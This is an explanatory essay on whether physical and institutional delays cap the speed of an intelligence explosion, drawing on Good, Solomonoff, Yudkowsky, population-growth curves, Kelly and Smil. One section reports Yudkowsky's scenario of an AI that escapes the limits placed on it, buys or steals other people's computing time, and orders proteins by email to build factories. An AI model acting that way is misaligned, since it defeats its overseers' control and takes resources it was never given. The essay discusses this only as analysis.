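# Physical delay and the speed of an intelligence explosion: can technological progress approach infinite speed?

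## What "infinite speed" means and which delays are at issue

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence that would begin once machines could design better machines. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and in 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modeled it mathematically, with each doubling of computing speed taking half as long as the one before. In this model, infinitely many doublings fit into a few years, so the speed of progress becomes infinite at a definite date. But better machines also need chips, power stations and experiments, which take time to build or run. Do these physical delays prevent progress from speeding up without limit?

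Some of the disagreement is about words. "Infinite" can loosely mean "very fast", and "progress" can refer to computing speed, intelligence or factory output.

### How growth can reach infinity

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so its doubling time (the time the quantity takes to double) stays constant, at 0.693 divided by the growth rate. Ed Felten's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (Princeton CITP) gives two examples: a bank balance growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3% doubles in about 23. Computing capacity also grew exponentially, doubling roughly every 18 months for fifty years, a ten-billion-fold increase. Exponential growth never reaches infinity. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking and the curve reaches infinity on a finite date, which mathematicians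 call finite-time blow-up.

The three quantities in this table all start at 1, and each grows at first by 0.1 a year.

| Growth | Equation | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Size after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dx/dt = 0.1 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years | 2 |
| Exponential | dx/dt = 0.1x | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 2.7 |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = 0.1x² | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 0.625 years | infinite |

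All three rows follow the equation dx/dt = a·x^p, where x is the quantity, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, a is a constant that scales that speed, and p determines how strongly the speed depends on x. With p = 1, a quantity twice as large grows twice as fast, and with p = 2 it grows four times as fast.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds the date of blow-up by adding up the time that each small step upward takes. A step of height dx takes dx/(a·x^p) years. If p is above 1, the higher steps go by so quickly that all of them together, from the starting value x0 to infinity, take only

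T = x0^(1−p) / (a(p−1)).

If p is 1 or less, the sum has no finite value and there is no such date.

With the table's values of x0 = 1 and a = 0.1, the formula gives T = 1/(0.1 × 1) = 10 years for p = 2. The quantity reaches 2 after five years and 100 only after 9.9, so nearly all of the explosion happens in the last few weeks. For p = 1 the solution is e^(0.1t), which is still finite after a century, at about 22,000. For p = ½ it is (1 + 0.05t)², which reaches only 36 in that time, and each doubling takes longer than the last, with the first three taking 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years. The blow-up time is also very sensitive to p. It is 100 years for p = 1.1 and 1,000 years for p = 1.01, so feedback strong enough to produce infinity in the model may not produce it soon.

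Real processes will not follow the equation exactly, so Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use it as a bound. If capability grows at least as fast as a·x^p with p above 1, blow-up happens no later than T. If the feedback is no stronger than p = 1 and the coefficient a stays bounded, blow-up does not happen. Their definition of a singularity also covers the case where speed becomes infinite while capability stays finite. For example, the curve 1 − √(1 − t) reaches a height of only 1 at t = 1, but its slope there is infinite.

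Growth can have a shrinking doubling time and still never reach infinity. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, Ord calculates, the curve is roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. The measure would reach about three trillion times its starting value in two years, but it would never become infinite. Growth at a rate proportional to x·log x also stays finite at every date. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who did most to popularise the word "singularity", preferred that form because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. In all these equations, each gain takes effect immediately, and adding a delay to the feedback loop changes what they predict.

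Hyperbolic growth does occur in practice, at least for a while. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to human population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. In their equation, the growth rate itself rises with the number of people, which is p above 1 in the notation used here. Lecture notes from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute say that living things do not generally grow this way, but that the equation fits the data. It fitted 24 estimates covering some 2,000 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and was more accurate than many professional projections in the 1970s and 1980s. Around 1993, population began to fall below the curve as birth rates declined. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, analysed data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found exponential growth at first, then hyperbolic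 growth from about 1700 that would reach infinity in 2030.

In the comments on Felten's Princeton CITP post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered Felten's claim that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time. Christiano replied that population once grew at 0.001% a year, later at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He is right about the past, but the missed date supports Felten's doubt about a literal infinity. A hyperbola can fit three centuries of data well and still be useless for predicting when the quantity will become infinite. AI modellers seem to accept this. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects the quantity to become infinite in reality, and takes the infinity as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then.

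### Speed, intelligence and production

"Explosion" can refer to three different things. One is a speed explosion, a rapid rise in how fast machines compute, whether or not they become more intelligent per step. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses a thought experiment about a society of simulated people in a simulated world to show how little this might change. If the computer runs everything a thousand times faster, the inhabitants notice no difference unless they can observe the outside world, which now seems much slower. If the computer sped up hyperbolically, their endless future would fit into a finite period of outside time, but they need not become more intelligent.

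If only the minds speed up, they have more time to reflect on each observation, which should improve their decisions, but they receive fewer observations per hour of thought. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a given amount of information, and much of the dispute about research is over where that limit lies.

An intelligence explosion proper would need better thinking, and it is unclear whether intelligence can rise forever. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that no mind can improve on, however fast it thinks. The formal measure of intelligence that Hutter uses averages performance over all possible tasks and runs from zero to one. The same progress can look infinite on another scale, such as Ord's example of the mean time between failures. A system that is right 99% of the time fails on average once in a hundred tasks, and one that is right 99.9%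 of the time fails once in a thousand. At 100% the gap between failures is infinite, although the only change is that the system no longer makes its few remaining errors.

An industrial explosion is rapid growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Forecast growth is fast but far from infinite. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year, compared with once every few decades today. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts the current doubling time of robot production at about three years, averaged over all types of robot.

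The three can also feed one another, in which case their delays combine. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops: AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and robots build more chip factories. Training a new leading model took about three months when they wrote. Getting new chip technology into factories and producing enough chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. An explosion driven by software alone can therefore go much faster than one that has to wait for new factories, though they expect all of these delays to shorten as AI improves.

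### Limits on the rate and limits on the size

A limit can apply to how fast a quantity grows or to how large it can get, and arguments about the singularity often confuse the two. Capping the quantity in the hyperbolic row of the table at a million would barely slow its growth. It would still go from 500,000 to 1,000,000 in about five minutes, shortly before the end of year ten.

If there is no ceiling but the growth rate is capped, so that doubling takes at least 0.693 years, the curve follows the hyperbola until it reaches 10 after nine years, then grows exponentially. At year ten, when the hyperbola would reach infinity, the capped curve is at 27. It reaches a million after about twenty and a half years and keeps growing. A cap on the absolute increase per year, rather than the percentage increase, would slow growth further and bend the curve towards a straight line.

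The amount of sunlight that falls on land limits how much solar energy the world can use. On the blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use grew at 2.3% a year, meeting it after 275 years would require solar panels of 20% efficiency on every square metre of land. At 23% a year, the world would reach the same limit in about 31 years.

Energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. It limits how fast an energy supply can grow from its own output, because the supply cannot double in much less than one payback time, even if there is plenty of empty desert left to build on. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* argues that payback time has a lower bound, because every function needs some mass of material and every kilogram of material takes some energy to produce.

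Davidson and colleagues estimate both kinds of limit for AI, though they say their estimates are very rough. They measure progress in effective compute, computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software. They see room for about 23 factors of ten of growth on Earth: 12 from software, 6 from chip technology and 5 from building more chips. They also think it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double about once a day, some 100 times the recent pace. Growth of 23 factors of ten is about 76 doublings, which would take eleven weeks at one a day and 19 years at the recent pace of one every three months. The two limits interact, since a process with more room has longer to accelerate and so may reach a higher top speed.

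### Physical, biological and institutional delays

A delay is the time between committing an input and being able to use what it produces. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, lists what would hold back even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": the speed of the outside world, missing data, unpredictable systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Sorting the delays among these by cause helps with the question of infinite speed.

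Physical delays come from the behaviour of matter and energy. A robot arm has inertia, so it takes force and time to start and stop. Friction turns some of its energy into heat, which takes roughly four times as long to flow out when the material is twice as thick. Chemical reactions run at rates that depend on temperature, concentration and catalysts. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. Ord gives an everyday example of a delay set by the speed of sound. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the howl builds in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel the distance.

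Biological delays come from the time it takes for cells to divide, bodies to develop and diseases to run their course. A fruit fly needs seven days to grow from egg to adult at 29 °C. Amodei notes that cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and studies of people years or even decades. These processes are physical too, but engineers cannot redesign a patient as they would a machine. They can sometimes avoid the delay without speeding up the biology, by running the experiment without the whole organism. Amodei expects new methods to replace some animal experiments with work on cells in a dish.

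Institutional delays come from permits, contracts, office hours, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Amodei gives nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators as examples of technologies held back by regulation or misplaced fear. A single project usually has several kinds of delay. A drug trial, for example, is slow partly because the disease progresses slowly and partly because of paperwork. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to the idea of an AI-driven economic explosion. It lists regulation and production bottlenecks as separate objections and leaves open how much weight each deserves.

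The words "friction" and "inertia" blur the line between physical and institutional delays, because people use them both literally and figuratively. A turbine rotor has inertia because it has mass, while a ministry's inertia is its reluctance to change. In economics, friction may mean the cost of finding a supplier. Anyone who argues that progress *cannot* become infinitely fast needs to show that there is a delay floor, meaning a minimum delay above zero that no technology can reduce. A list of things that are slow today is not enough. Institutional delays cannot provide a floor, because people can in principle remove them, for example by abolishing a permit requirement, although these delays may well set the pace in practice while the rules remain. Physical delays are not all at their minimum either, because engineers can often make parts smaller and distances shorter.

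Writers on this question hold, broadly, four views. Some argue that the loop has no built-in speed limit, since each improvement shortens the wait for the next. Others answer that physical processes limit the rate, because intelligence cannot speed up machines, reactions and organisms indefinitely. A third view accepts such a limit but still expects growth far faster than any in economic history, though finite at every date. Finally, some writers use "singularity" as a metaphor for change so radical that people living before it cannot picture life afterwards.

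## The argument that self-improving machines could reach infinite speed

The argument that machine self-improvement has no speed limit goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. The new machine could then design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and described the first ultraintelligent machine as "the last invention that man need ever make".

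Good predicted very rapid progress, not infinite speed. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he had imagined teaching a machine how it was constructed and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development of science to follow, with major advances in medicine every month, and guessed 1978 as the date. According to a note, by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed.

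His argument does not imply infinite speed either, because a chain of ever better machines can level off. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale, the second 1.5, the third 1.75 and the fourth 1.875. If the pattern continues, every machine outscores its designer, but none reaches 2. The size of the steps depends on how much intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and describes three possibilities. In a "fizzle", each further gain requires exponentially more computing, so self-improvement soon stalls. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy, perhaps until its doubling time is between a month and a year. In an "explosion", a machine gains so much from improving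 itself that it far outgrows the rest of the economy.

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence for an intelligence explosion. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests that intelligence does not become exponentially harder to improve. People have also never been able to use the gains from their inventions to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could. He admits that this version of the evolutionary argument is "incredibly oversimplified".

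Reaching infinite speed requires both good returns and ever shorter gaps between generations of machines. If each generation is 10% better than the last but always takes a year to design, growth is only exponential.

### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put rates on the loop. He started from a machine that can do a computer scientist's job. Adding such machines enlarges the community of computer scientists, a larger community makes computers cheaper sooner, and cheaper computers buy more machines. Two equations describe this:

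dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

- c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together. It starts at 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1.
- R is yearly spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole original community has.
- A is the growth rate of x when the community has its original size.
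- t is time in years.

In the first equation, the community grows by the money spent times what each dollar buys. The second equation concerns the natural logarithm of x, whose slope is the percentage growth rate of x. Solomonoff assumed that the original community doubles computing power per dollar every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. A community twice as large doubles it in two years, and one a hundred times as large doubles it in about two weeks.

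To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = A·c·x. The first gives x·dt = dc/R, so dx = (A/R)·c·dc. Adding up these small changes from the start, where both c and x are 1, gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into the first equation leaves a single equation for the community:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square appears because a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate and has already made it cheaper while growing to its present size. Once c is large, the other terms hardly matter and growth follows dc/dt = (A/2)·c², the hyperbolic case with p = 2. The community then becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R.

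| Spending R | Time to infinity, as Solomonoff printed it | Time from solving the equation directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The printed times are about 0.1 year too long, which makes no substantive difference. Money matters surprisingly little, since cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. At R = 0.1, the community reaches twice its original size after 5.3 years, ten times after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9 years. If computing had kept doubling every four years, the same spending would have produced a community only 4.3 times the original size after eleven years.

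Solomonoff also estimated that what he called the "infinity point" would come around 2036, provided that someone had written the software by 2025. He guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so hardware equal to 10,000 brains would have cost $100 billion. If prices halved every four years, that would fall to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which gives the 2036 date.

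He did not take the infinity literally, writing that such infinities in science usually mean that the equations break down as the infinity approaches. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. It had done so up to that point only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could offer only "a faith based on performance of the past" that undiscovered technologies would continue the trend. His fallback prediction, which he thought very likely, was that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

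This fallback claim is bolder than it looks. In the model, the hundredfold community arrives only six weeks before infinity, when computing power per dollar is doubling every 15 days. Manufacturers would have to turn each new design into working chips at that pace, and the equations include no delay for this step.

Whether diminishing returns prevent infinite speed depends on where they occur. If a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work, the exponent p falls from 2 to 1.5 and the speed still becomes infinite. If instead computing gets harder to improve as it gets better, so that with computers ten times as good, each further percentage gain takes ten times as much research, p falls to 1 and growth is only exponential. Solomonoff expected increasing returns. In an afterthought to the essay, he argued that a machine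 with n times the capacity would do much more than n times the research, because its parts could share their ideas in full detail, while human scientists have to talk.

### Yudkowsky's series of halving times

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the argument in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. It needs no calculus. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve. They spend two years on the first doubling. Now they think twice as fast, so the next two years of work, as they experience it, take only one year on the calendar. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

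2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

Each term covers half of the time still left before year four, so the total never exceeds four years. At each doubling, the speed is 4/(4 − t), where t is the years since the start. This is again the hyperbolic curve with p = 2, here with a = ¼.

The total time would be finite even if speed did not double with each generation. If each generation of computers were only 10% faster than the last and the first took one year, the total would be 11 years. The series describes a speed explosion, since it does not require the AIs to become more intelligent. If they also became better at research, the later terms would shrink even faster.

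The argument assumes several things, most importantly that hardware design and manufacture speed up along with thought. The original two years cover everything between one generation of computers and the next, from designing the chips to making, testing and installing them. The series divides this whole period by the speed of the AIs. After ten doublings, when the AIs think 1,024 times as fast as at the start, the next generation has to go from first sketch to working machine in 17 hours, and after twenty doublings in one minute.

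A second premise is that every doubling takes the same two years of subjective work, no matter how many came before. The AIs must also be able to move to the new computers immediately, and someone must pay for more of these computers each day. Finally, computers must have no maximum speed, and there are physical reasons to doubt this.

It is also unclear what the historical pace of progress measures. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if engineers at the chipmaker Intel had to work with the computers of 1998, or if someone gave them sealed machines from 2018. He thought it badly mistaken to expect progress to slow down or speed up in proportion to computer speed. This suggests that faster tools alone do little for chip design, but it leaves open what takes up the rest of the time. If it is mostly human thought, AIs will remove the main obstacle by replacing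 the engineers, but if much of it is waiting for factories, that wait will limit the AIs after a few doublings.

### Can intelligence get around its own delays?

Defenders of the loop argue, with good reason, that an intelligent system will look for a way around any particular bottleneck. Yudkowsky contrasts an AI with a nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and graphite in which a rod that absorbs neutrons can stop the reaction. If such a rod stood in the way of its goals, a rational agent would do the equivalent of pushing it back out or rearranging itself to escape its effect, which uranium bricks do not do.

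In his explosion scenario, the AI replaces a slow industrial process with a quicker one at each step. It starts by rewriting its own software and buying or stealing time on other people's computers, rather than building chip factories. By the time those gains run out, it has learned to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories, which then build faster processors.

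The scenario has some force as an argument for rapid growth, since today's factories are a poor guide to the fastest possible ones. But even this route includes a three-day wait for a delivery. To reach infinite speed, the AI would have to shorten each remaining step without limit, because the later terms of the series become shorter than any fixed delay. Being able to replace any given slow method with a faster one does not guarantee that methods can keep getting faster forever.

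The first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, also shows how much a small delay can matter. According to Yudkowsky, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew, doubling its output every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without them, each neutron would have produced only 0.9946 others and the reaction would have died out, so the delayed neutrons limited how fast it could grow. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without this delay, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

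Yudkowsky uses the pile as an illustration and says he does not mean to argue by analogy, but it still helps show where the disagreement over AI lies. If software improvements and existing computers alone can sustain growth, slow factories will not hold back the start of an explosion. If growth needs even a small contribution from new factories to continue, the factories set its pace. The pile does not become infinitely fast in either case, because both doubling times are constant.

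### A curve that reached infinity in November 2026

The doomsday curve of von Foerster, Mora and Amiot is the most famous precedent for a feedback loop that ends in infinity. Its mechanism resembles Solomonoff's, with people in place of machines. Most species grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that humans, who can communicate and cooperate, might do the opposite: more people would make a more capable society, which could support faster growth. Their fitted formula for the number of people N in year t was

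N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. Since the exponent is almost 1, halving the time left to that date almost exactly doubles the population. The data typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the choice of a Friday the thirteenth was showmanship. Von Foerster had trained as a magician. According to MacEachern in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, his papers show that the authors first planned to have humanity "choke" to death before they settled on having it squeezed.

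The table compares the formula's value at the middle of each year with the real population. The 1960 figure comes from FRED's *Population, Total for World* (2026) and the 1992 to 2012 figures from FRED's *Population, Total for World* (2014), both of which use World Bank data. The 2020 figure comes from *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024), and the 2026 figure is a United Nations projection in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

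| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1992 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 1997 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 2012 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

The collapse did not happen on the predicted day, as UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reported. The population was growing by less than 1% a year.

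Falling birth rates slowed growth decades before population dropped below the curve. According to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, the growth rate peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and had fallen below 1% by 2020. The formula required only about 1.6% in 1963, so population was at first growing faster than predicted. By the mid-1970s it was growing more slowly than predicted. The World Bank figures imply growth of 1.85% a year between 1972 and 1977, when the formula required 1.91%. But the earlier surplus kept the total on or above the curve for nearly two more decades, so the forecast still looked excellent even though growth had stopped accelerating. An AI forecast checked only against the level reached so far could also look accurate after the acceleration it predicts has stopped.

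Von Foerster and colleagues did not claim that the population explosion was inevitable. They recommended cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

A physical delay would eventually have stopped the curve. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) reports that critics pointed out that humanity cannot double in less than the nine months it takes for a baby to develop. The formula's doubling time does not fall to nine months until May 2025, when the predicted population is about 120 billion. The true minimum is longer, since newborns need well over a decade before they can have children of their own, and the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza later built a minimum time into the curve. The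 critics were right that the population could not become infinite, but this delay played no part in what actually happened, because the feedback broke down some fifty years before the length of pregnancy could have limited growth.

The fit was also less informative than it seemed. The authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the predictions appeared to converge on one date. Yet *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve with an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

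### Hyperbolic growth in economic history

The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve a firmer economic basis in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which uses population estimates going back a million years. In his model, each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and everyone can then use it. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. For most of history, better technology increased population rather than income, because population grew until income fell back to subsistence level. These assumptions make the percentage growth rate of population proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with p = 2.

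Kremer also used a test that did not require fitting a curve. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This supports the feedback between people and ideas, but with so few regions, differences in climate, crops and animals could also explain much of the ranking.

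In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a growth equation to the world's total economic output since 10,000 BCE. He included random shocks, so the equation gives a range of possible futures. In the median future, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman did not treat this as a literal forecast, and growth in recent decades has been slower than his fitted model predicts. The early figures are also uncertain because nobody measured output in the ancient world. Researchers reconstruct it largely from rough population estimates and assumptions about how close people lived to subsistence.

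*1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019) connects this history with AI. In the old loop, people developed technology, which allowed the population to grow. Around 1960 technology stopped having this effect on population, because richer societies stopped having more children. AI might repair the loop by turning money directly into researchers, as Solomonoff's first equation describes. A company does not have to wait for AI researchers to be born and grow up, and it has no reason to want fewer of them as it gets richer.

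This is the best use of the historical evidence for the view that the loop has no speed limit. It gives a reason to expect growth to accelerate again once AI can do research. But it provides no evidence about the last stage before infinite speed, when the doubling time has to fall below every physical delay. Even at its fastest, in 1963, world population was doubling about every 35 years, which left ample time for babies to grow up and for farmers to clear new land.

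## The argument that matter and living things hold progress back

World population stopped accelerating long before the length of pregnancy could limit it, so its history does not show what happens when a feedback loop runs into a physical delay. The case that such delays will restrain AI rests instead on a general argument about machines, materials and organisms:

1. Progress in most technologies includes steps that move, transform or grow matter.
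2. Each of these steps has a minimum duration.
3. Computing sped up as much as it did because it almost stopped moving matter.
4. Faster thinking therefore leaves the other steps as slow as before, and they come to set the pace.

Suppose a one-year project consists of nine months of thinking and three months of building and testing. With infinitely fast thinking, it would still take three months.

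Today's equipment sets minimum durations, but these show only that an intelligence explosion would start slowly. Infinite speed is impossible only if at least one step in the improvement loop has a minimum duration that better technology cannot reduce.

### The cost of moving things faster

The simplest such step is carrying an object from one place to another. Say an object of mass m has to cover a distance L in time t, starting and ending at rest. It accelerates steadily for the first half of the time and brakes for the second half. Covering L/2 in t/2 takes an acceleration of 4L/t², so the top speed, reached halfway, is 2L/t. The energy of motion at that point is

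E = ½m(2L/t)² = 2mL²/t²

Halving the time therefore takes four times the energy. The motor also has only half as long to supply it, so the power goes up eightfold. The peak power is the force times the top speed, or 8mL²/t³. For one kilogram moving one metre, the figures are:

| Time for the move | Top speed | Peak energy | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 m/s | 2 joules | 8 watts |
| 0.1 seconds | 20 m/s | 200 joules | 8 kilowatts |
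| 0.01 seconds | 200 m/s | 20,000 joules | 8 megawatts |

Eight megawatts is the output of a large offshore wind turbine. Brakes can recover much of the energy for the next move, but the motor still has to deliver the power.

At some speed the object breaks. Take a bar of length L that a motor pushes from one end. The material at that end has to accelerate all the material in front of it, which puts it under a stress of density × L × acceleration. Setting this stress equal to the strength of the material, with the acceleration of 4L/t² from above, gives the shortest time in which the bar can move by its own length:

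t = 2L·√(density/strength)

Strong steel has a density of 7,850 kilograms per cubic metre and can withstand a stress of about a billion pascals, so a metre-long bar needs at least 5.6 milliseconds. Its acceleration would be about 13,000 times that of gravity. Carbon fibre, which is stronger and lighter, would cut the time to a little over one millisecond. A magnetic field that pulled on the whole bar at once could move it faster still, because no part of the bar would have to push the rest.

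The shortest time in which a part can move its own length is proportional to that length, so small parts can do it in much less time than large ones. A steel part one millimetre long could do it in 5.6 microseconds. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a study of how far computing can speed up, Anders Sandberg points out that the response times of many physical devices grow in proportion to their size. Large machines therefore respond very slowly compared with a fast controller. A processor running at three billion cycles a second completes about 17 million cycles in the shortest time a one-metre steel bar needs to move its own length.

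Sandberg adds that measuring faster is also hard. A sensor that takes more readings per second collects less light or sound for each one, and eventually random noise obscures the signal. A fast mind needs brighter light or more sensitive instruments to watch the world at its own speed.

### Why inertia is rarely the limit

Few machines run near the strength limit. A robot arm that takes half a second to move a part one metre is about 90 times slower than the steel bar at its fastest. Wear, vibration and the price of motors limit a machine's speed long before the metal would fail. Literal inertia therefore explains little about how long today's factories take to make things.

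Heat usually spreads more slowly than machine parts can move. The time it takes to spread through a solid is roughly the thickness squared divided by the thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly the material evens out temperature differences. For a metre of ordinary steel, this is about 23 hours, some fifteen million times as long as the fastest mechanical move over the same distance. Thinner parts shorten this time, though no motor can. Heat spreads through a millimetre of steel in less than a tenth of a second.

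Chemical reactions can take even longer. Builders commonly judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, because cement and water keep reacting for weeks. Assembly adds delay when one part has to be in place before the next can go on, and half-finished goods often spend longer waiting for a machine than being worked on by it. Better scheduling can remove much of this waiting, but making concrete harden faster requires a different recipe. A forecast of how fast an AI-run factory could work therefore depends on which of these delays it would face.

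### Kelly on "thinkism"

The best-known statement of the argument, Kevin Kelly's *Thinkism* (2008), is about experiments rather than factories. Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagined that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "not much". He was criticizing an early version of Yudkowsky's scenario of the AI that orders proteins by post.

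Kelly argues that biological and physical delays limit the speed of progress. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading the existing literature alone, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need to build a collider to learn something new about subatomic particles. Simulations can run faster than the real thing, but researchers must check them against cells that live at their usual pace. Kelly expects AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, and to ask questions that no human would ask, but he denies that the discoveries would be instant.

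Protein folding only partly supports Kelly's argument. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, now predicts the shapes of most proteins from their sequences in minutes, often saving biologists months of laboratory work per protein. But it learned from a large collection of protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades, so the first answers did take the calendar time Kelly said they must. His argument is strongest where nobody has collected the data, and it weakens as data accumulate.

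### Smil's "Moore's Curse"

Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and materials, bases his objection on past rates of improvement. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, he argues that the microchip has given people unrealistic expectations of technology in general. His figures, with the doubling times they imply, are:

| What improved | Period | Rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
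| Transistors on a chip | since the 1970s | 46% | 1.5 years |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 5.6% | 12 years |
| Light per watt, outdoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 2.6% | 27 years |
| Fuel efficiency of new US cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| US corn yields | since 1950 | 2% | 35 years |
| Energy needed per tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% | 41 years (to halve) |
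| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 20th century | 1.5% | 46 years |

Travel has hardly become faster since 1958, when the Boeing 707 cruised at 885 km/h. Smil repeated the argument in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2023. According to *What's so funny 'bout peace, love, and exponential economic growth?* in *Faster, Please!*, he regards exponential growth outside information technology as hype. But most of the rates in his own table are exponential, even if they are twenty or thirty times lower than the rate for chips.

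Most of the technologies on Smil's list are physical, and corn is biological, but he measures how fast they improved, not how long any step takes. People achieved these rates with the researchers, money and incentives they had, so the figures don't show what ten thousand times as much research would have achieved. Some of the rates also reflect a limit on how much a technology can improve. No turbine can turn more than 100% of its heat into electricity, so its efficiency cannot keep doubling however fast engineers work. Other rates reflect cost and regulation. For example, airlines gave up Concorde even though it flew twice as fast as the 707.

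According to Smil's *A Moore's Law—for Bombs* (2022), the explosive power of weapons has increased even more than the number of transistors on a chip, which rose from 2,300 on Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to more than 50 billion half a century later. Skyscrapers, by comparison, became only 2.4 times as tall. Explosive power grew this much because physicists found a new source of energy in the atomic nucleus, which they could not have done by refining TNT. Slow progress with matter is therefore common but not universal, and the exceptions come from switching to a different physical process. An AI that is good at science might find more such exceptions.

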